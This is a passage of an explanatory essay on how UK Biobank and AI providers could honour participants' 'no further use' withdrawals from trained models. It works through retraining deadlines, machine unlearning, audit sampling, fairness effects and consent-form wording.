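The most dependable promise under "no further use" is that no new model will train on her data. Kota, in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, argues that providers can guarantee and audit this today, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable enough to be the basis for legal compliance. Kota is a product manager at Microsoft, which has an interest in the answer, but *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation*, a review of AI that judges faces, recommends the same minimum. It says consent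 forms should guarantee removal from future retraining and disclose that the data may still have some influence on the existing model.

UK Biobank already does part of this when it removes a withdrawn participant's files from projects on its platform. To cover models properly, the exclusion should apply to her data whether researchers use it to train, adjust or test a model, and to any data that other researchers derived from it. UK Biobank requires research groups to return individual-level results, such as measurements computed from scans, and passes useful ones on to other groups. It could therefore remove her heart scan while other groups kept using the heart volume calculated from it. The files of returned results have a participant code on each row, so UK Biobank could find and delete her rows.

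A provider could also keep the promise literally but defeat its purpose by starting a new model from the old one's parameters, rather than random ones, and training it only on people who stayed. The new training would not use the participant's data, but the new model would retain whatever the old one had learned from her. The biobank should either forbid this after a "no further use" withdrawal or tell her that it happens.

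As evidence, the provider could adapt the paperwork that UK Biobank requires for derived data. Researchers must state the version of the data they used, the number of participants, any exclusions, and the software. For large files, they also supply an MD5 checksum, a type of hash. A training record would also need the list of participant codes and a stronger hash, such as SHA-256, because MD5 detects accidental damage but people can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

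A provider's list can look honest and still leave out data that the provider used. The platform's own log of which files each training job opened would be harder to falsify, but only if it is complete. After the April 2026 incident, UK Biobank obtained the platform's archived logs back to mid-2024, but its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) warns that they may have gaps. Deciding what the log must contain before training begins would be safer than reconstructing it after someone withdraws consent.

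### Replacing the models that already exist

The strongest promise a biobank could make about existing models is to retrain or retire them by a stated date. Porter and colleagues want hospitals to write such deadlines into their contracts with AI suppliers, together with a register that links each model to its training data. UK Biobank has published no such rule, so applying a deadline to a "no further use" withdrawal is an inference.

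Based on UK Biobank's figures, six months seems a reasonable deadline. UK Biobank began recruiting in 2006 and has had about 2,000 full withdrawals since then, or roughly 100 a year. Retraining twice a year would cover about 50 withdrawals at a time. People who withdraw would wait three months on average, plus the time needed to train and test the new version.

Porter and colleagues recommend returning to the previous version if an updated model fails its safety checks, but after a withdrawal that would put the participant's data back into use. The provider should finish testing early enough to make a second attempt before the deadline. If the second attempt also fails, the provider has to switch the model off or admit to participants that it missed the date.

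Approximate unlearning without a proof could reduce her influence in the meantime, but is a poor substitute for retraining. *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records* (Chen, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested six such methods on a model trained on Oxford hospital records. When 10% of the records were removed, a membership test scored 0.51 to 0.53, little better than the 0.5 expected by chance. When only 1% were removed, it scored 0.73 to 0.80, compared with 0.52 for a retrained model. Fifty people out of 500,000 are 0.01%, one hundredth of the smallest share tested.

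### Promising a number

A biobank can state a useful ε only for certain models, such as a simple risk score or a final layer on top of a public network. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, says that nobody has a good understanding of how far most unlearning methods can be certified.

*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) proposes training in two stages to prepare for withdrawals. The provider trains a first model on a version of the data that is protected to limit what anyone could learn about a person from it, then continues training on the original data. When someone withdraws, the provider returns to the first model and repeats the second stage without that person's data. In tests on four datasets, this method performed about as well as exact and certified methods. But the guarantee is only as strong as the protection, because the first model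 still learned from the protected version of the person's record.

Few participants will know what ε = 1 means. The biobank could instead say that if a test wrongly flags 1 in 100 properly retrained models as still retaining the data, it can flag at most about 3 in 100 of the unlearned ones. The biobank should also say whom the number covers. Xue and colleagues describe certified methods that treat everyone who leaves together as one unit, so a provider could state a single ε for all fifty.

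### Calling suppression by its name

Suppression is common, and people mostly disagree about whether it should count as erasure. When Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, consulted on generative AI, developers mainly called retraining impractical and preferred to filter outputs, according to its *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. Civil society groups argued that developing and using a model is unlawful if the developer can't uphold people's rights over their data.

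A biobank can offer a suppression filter without taking a side, as long as it describes the filter as extra protection and doesn't tell the participant that her data has gone. Filters do very little for a model that predicts risks. A filter could stop a chatbot from repeating a sentence from her medical notes, but a stroke model only returns a percentage for the patient the doctor asks about. Her data has slightly shifted that percentage for every patient, and a filter can't undo the shift.

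### Fifty people and three models

Suppose fifty people choose "no further use". Their data helped to train three stroke models: one that researchers use only inside the biobank's secure platform, one that the provider released to 40 hospitals, and one that it published online, where strangers have copied the parameters. The biobank could still make these promises:

| Promise | Platform model | Hospital model | Published model |
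|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from future training | Yes | Yes, for the provider's updates | Yes, for the provider's next version |
| Retirement or retraining by a date | Yes | Yes, if contracts require every hospital to replace its copy | Only for the provider's own copy |
| Removal with a stated ε | Yes, if the model's design allows it | Yes, on the same condition, once every hospital has replaced its copy | Only if the provider built the guarantee in before publishing |
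| Suppression | Yes | Only where the provider controls the software | No |

The platform model is the easy case because UK Biobank could check the new model's training list against the fifty codes, move every project to the new version on the same day, and delete the old file. UK LLC currently has only this case because it doesn't let researchers export models.

With the hospital model, the provider depends on 40 other organisations. It could put an expiry date in the software, so that the old version would stop working even at a hospital that ignored its emails. The hospitals would need plenty of warning, because a stroke tool that suddenly stops working could harm patients. Some hospitals may also have trained their copy further on their own patients' data, and they would have to repeat that work on the new version.

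For the published model, the provider can post a replacement, mark the old version as withdrawn and ask people to switch, but it can't make them. A guarantee can cover existing copies only if it was built into the model before release, which means the provider must have trained the model with differential privacy. An ε of 1 for each participant would then apply to each of the fifty separately, even in copies the provider doesn't control. Limiting ε to 1 for all fifty together would have required an ε of about 0.02 per person, and far more noise.

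Publication is therefore the last chance to give people who withdraw later any guarantee about that version. UK Biobank currently lets researchers judge for themselves whether a model could reproduce participants' data and whether it is safe to share. Its Oversight Committee now sees a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt trained models into reproducing such data, and wants a faster review of the risk.

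The platform's reopening is a good opportunity for UK Biobank to make that check. UK Biobank plans to inspect the files that researchers want to take off the platform, by hand at first and automatically by early 2027. During the same inspection, it could register each model that leaves, along with its hash, training list and recipients. Caixin reported in mid-November that UK Biobank will also review how well research institutions can manage data. During that review, it could ask the institutions whether they know where all their models are.

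### Checking a sample

Suppose all 50 people's data went into each of 40 models. Removing one person from one model counts as one removal, so there are 2,000 removals to check. A computer can compare 50 codes with 40 training lists in seconds. Checking whether the lists are accurate takes much more work, because an auditor may have to visit providers, inspect disks or rerun part of the training, so the auditor can do this for a random sample.

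If a share p of all removals failed, the chance that 300 random checks would find no failures is

(1 − p)^300

If a model fails each check independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 checks is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. An auditor who finds no failures in 300 checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives approximately the same limit. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

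With no failures found in 300 of the 2,000 removals, as many as 18 of the rest could still have failed. The public can use this result to judge how well the system works, but a participant can't use it to confirm that her own removal succeeded.

The sample also has to be spread across many models. If the auditor checks all fifty people in only six models, that makes 300 checks, but all fifty checks on a model would fail if the provider had skipped retraining it. The auditor has in effect checked only six models, and six clean results can't rule out a failure rate of 39% among models. It would be better to check seven or eight randomly chosen people in each of the 40 models.

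The calculation assumes that every check detects a failure when there is one, but a membership test may miss some. If it catches only 37% of failures, as in the earlier stroke example, a sample with no detected failures gives an upper bound of about 2.7% on the failure rate. That test also wrongly flags 1% of correct removals, so 300 correct removals would produce about three false alarms. Sampling works better with inspections of files and logs, which are less likely to miss failures or raise false alarms.

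UK Biobank plans a similar audit, which it calls "risk-based", of the data that researchers downloaded before 2024. It would presumably visit the institutions it considers riskiest. That is a sensible way to find undeleted copies, but the 1% calculation doesn't apply because the sample isn't random. To estimate the failure rate among the roughly 700 institutions that haven't confirmed deletion, UK Biobank would also need to visit some at random. Fewer than 60 random visits that found no undeleted copies would rule out a failure rate of 5%, but ruling out 1% would take about 240.

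### Is retraining worth the cost?

Kota argues against retraining when the original training was lawful, only one person is asking, and tests show that the model isn't memorising or leaking data. Retraining would then do little for that person's privacy, because their influence is spread across a huge number of parameters. If any of these conditions fails, Kota would reconsider including the request in a planned update. Kota acknowledges that no regulator has tested this position through enforcement.

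This is a reasonable argument about privacy, but it doesn't meet her request to end the use of her data. Retraining is also less of a burden for a biobank than for an internet company. Chen, Thakur and colleagues call it impractical partly because a company like Google could receive millions of deletion requests a month, but UK Biobank has averaged about two full withdrawals a week.

Some models will still be too expensive to retrain twice a year. Porter and colleagues suggest full retraining as the default for small models, and for high-risk ones when the number of requests allows it. For systems that expect frequent requests, they suggest dividing the training data into parts from the start. A provider that can't afford either could promise to exclude the withdrawn data from the next planned version and give that version's date. This promise is weaker, but a participant can understand it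 and check whether the date has passed.

### What if some groups leave more often?

People who withdraw are unlikely to be a random sample. In September 2026, Britain's health innovation minister told MPs that mistrust of the American software company Palantir was driving patients to opt out of sharing their National Health Service (NHS) data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). Opt-outs rose by about 60,000 in four months. Opting out of NHS data sharing is different from leaving a biobank, but the same mistrust could lead to both, and it is more common in some communities than in others.

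The effect depends on how many similar people remain. If 25,000 participants have had a stroke and all fifty people who withdrew are among them, the model loses 0.2% of its stroke cases. If only 500 participants have a certain rare disease and all fifty who withdrew have it, the model loses 10% of those cases, and its predictions for such patients may get noticeably worse.

The method of removal can do more damage to fairness than the departures themselves. Chen, Thakur and colleagues measured how much a model's ability to predict deaths in intensive care varied between ethnic groups, using the standard deviation of the share of deaths it caught in each group. They then removed a random 5% of the training records:

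| Model | Variation between groups (lower is fairer) | Overall performance (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.041 | 0.853 |
| Retrained | 0.041 | 0.847 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.048 | 0.773 |
| One Newton step | 0.077 | 0.805 |

Retraining left fairness unchanged here, while the Newton step nearly doubled the variation. These figures are averages of five runs, and the Newton step's results differed widely between runs. Retraining can also worsen fairness. For COVID-19 screening at hospitals in Portsmouth, it raised the variation from 0.087 to 0.099, though gradient ascent raised it further, to 0.118. Because the records were removed at random, the experiments don't show what would happen if many people from one group withdrew.

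A provider can partly correct for uneven departures by giving more weight to the people who remain. If 500 of 5,000 people in a group leave, counting each of the other 4,500 as 1.11 people restores the group's share of the training data. This works well only if the people who left were similar to those who remain. If the sickest people left, no weighting can recover the information in their records. The provider should then report how well the model works for that group and, if necessary, warn doctors against using it for them.

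Refusing withdrawals would keep the data more complete for a while, but it would be unfair to the people who wanted to leave. It would also give communities that already distrust the biobank a good reason not to join.

### Can researchers still reproduce old findings?

A scientist checking a published result may need the same data and the same model. Withdrawal leaves the published article as it is, as Melham and colleagues accept, but nobody can repeat the original analysis exactly once the biobank has destroyed fifty people's records and the provider has deleted the old model.

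For most findings, the difference would be too small to matter. Even if all fifty leavers had a disease that affects 5% of participants, the measured rate would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points, well within the statistical uncertainty (standard error) of about 0.03 points. For the rare disease with 500 cases, losing fifty of them would lower the measured rate by 10%, about twice the standard error, so a repeated study might reach a different conclusion.

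Neural networks vary between training runs even on the same data, so a reproduction should count as successful if its result falls within the normal range, even if it doesn't match exactly. The original researchers can publish the data version, the number of participants and the variation between several training runs. The biobank can then publish how many people have left since.

If a doctor missed a stroke after relying on the old model, investigators may want to know what it predicted. A hospital that saved each prediction in the patient's notes, along with the model version, could tell them without keeping the model. To rerun the old model, they would need a locked copy. The biobank should tell participants about any such exception when they withdraw.

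### What should the consent form say?

Some American universities already warn people about the limits of withdrawing data after a model is trained. Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2025) suggests this sentence for consent forms: "Once used to train AI, data typically cannot be withdrawn." The University of Kentucky's wording is milder, saying that after training "it may not be possible to withdraw or remove" the data.

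Both sentences warn people before they join, which is better than saying nothing, but neither describes what the researchers will do. The Rutgers version could discourage someone from withdrawing, even though the researchers could still leave her data out of every later model and perhaps retrain the current one. A provider might treat the warning as permission not to try either.

Rutgers recommends writing consent forms for a reading age of about eleven or twelve. A biobank with suitable contracts could write, at roughly that level: "If you choose 'no further use', we will not use your data to train any new AI model. Within six months, we will retrain or switch off the models we control. We cannot get back copies of models that researchers have already published. Those copies may keep a trace of your data."

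Some participants will still expect full erasure, and better consent forms can't help people who joined UK Biobank between 2006 and 2010. But *The research relationship* concludes that continuing communication matters more than the wording of those forms. If so, UK Biobank could write to current participants about trained models now, before they have any reason to leave.

When someone withdraws, the biobank could confirm it with two letters. The first would list the kinds of models her data may have reached and the date by which the biobank expects each provider to finish acting on her withdrawal. The second, sent after that date, would list which providers had finished, which had not, and which copies nobody could recall. If she chose "no further use", which currently also implies "no further contact", the biobank would need her permission to send the second letter and should ask for it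 before she leaves.
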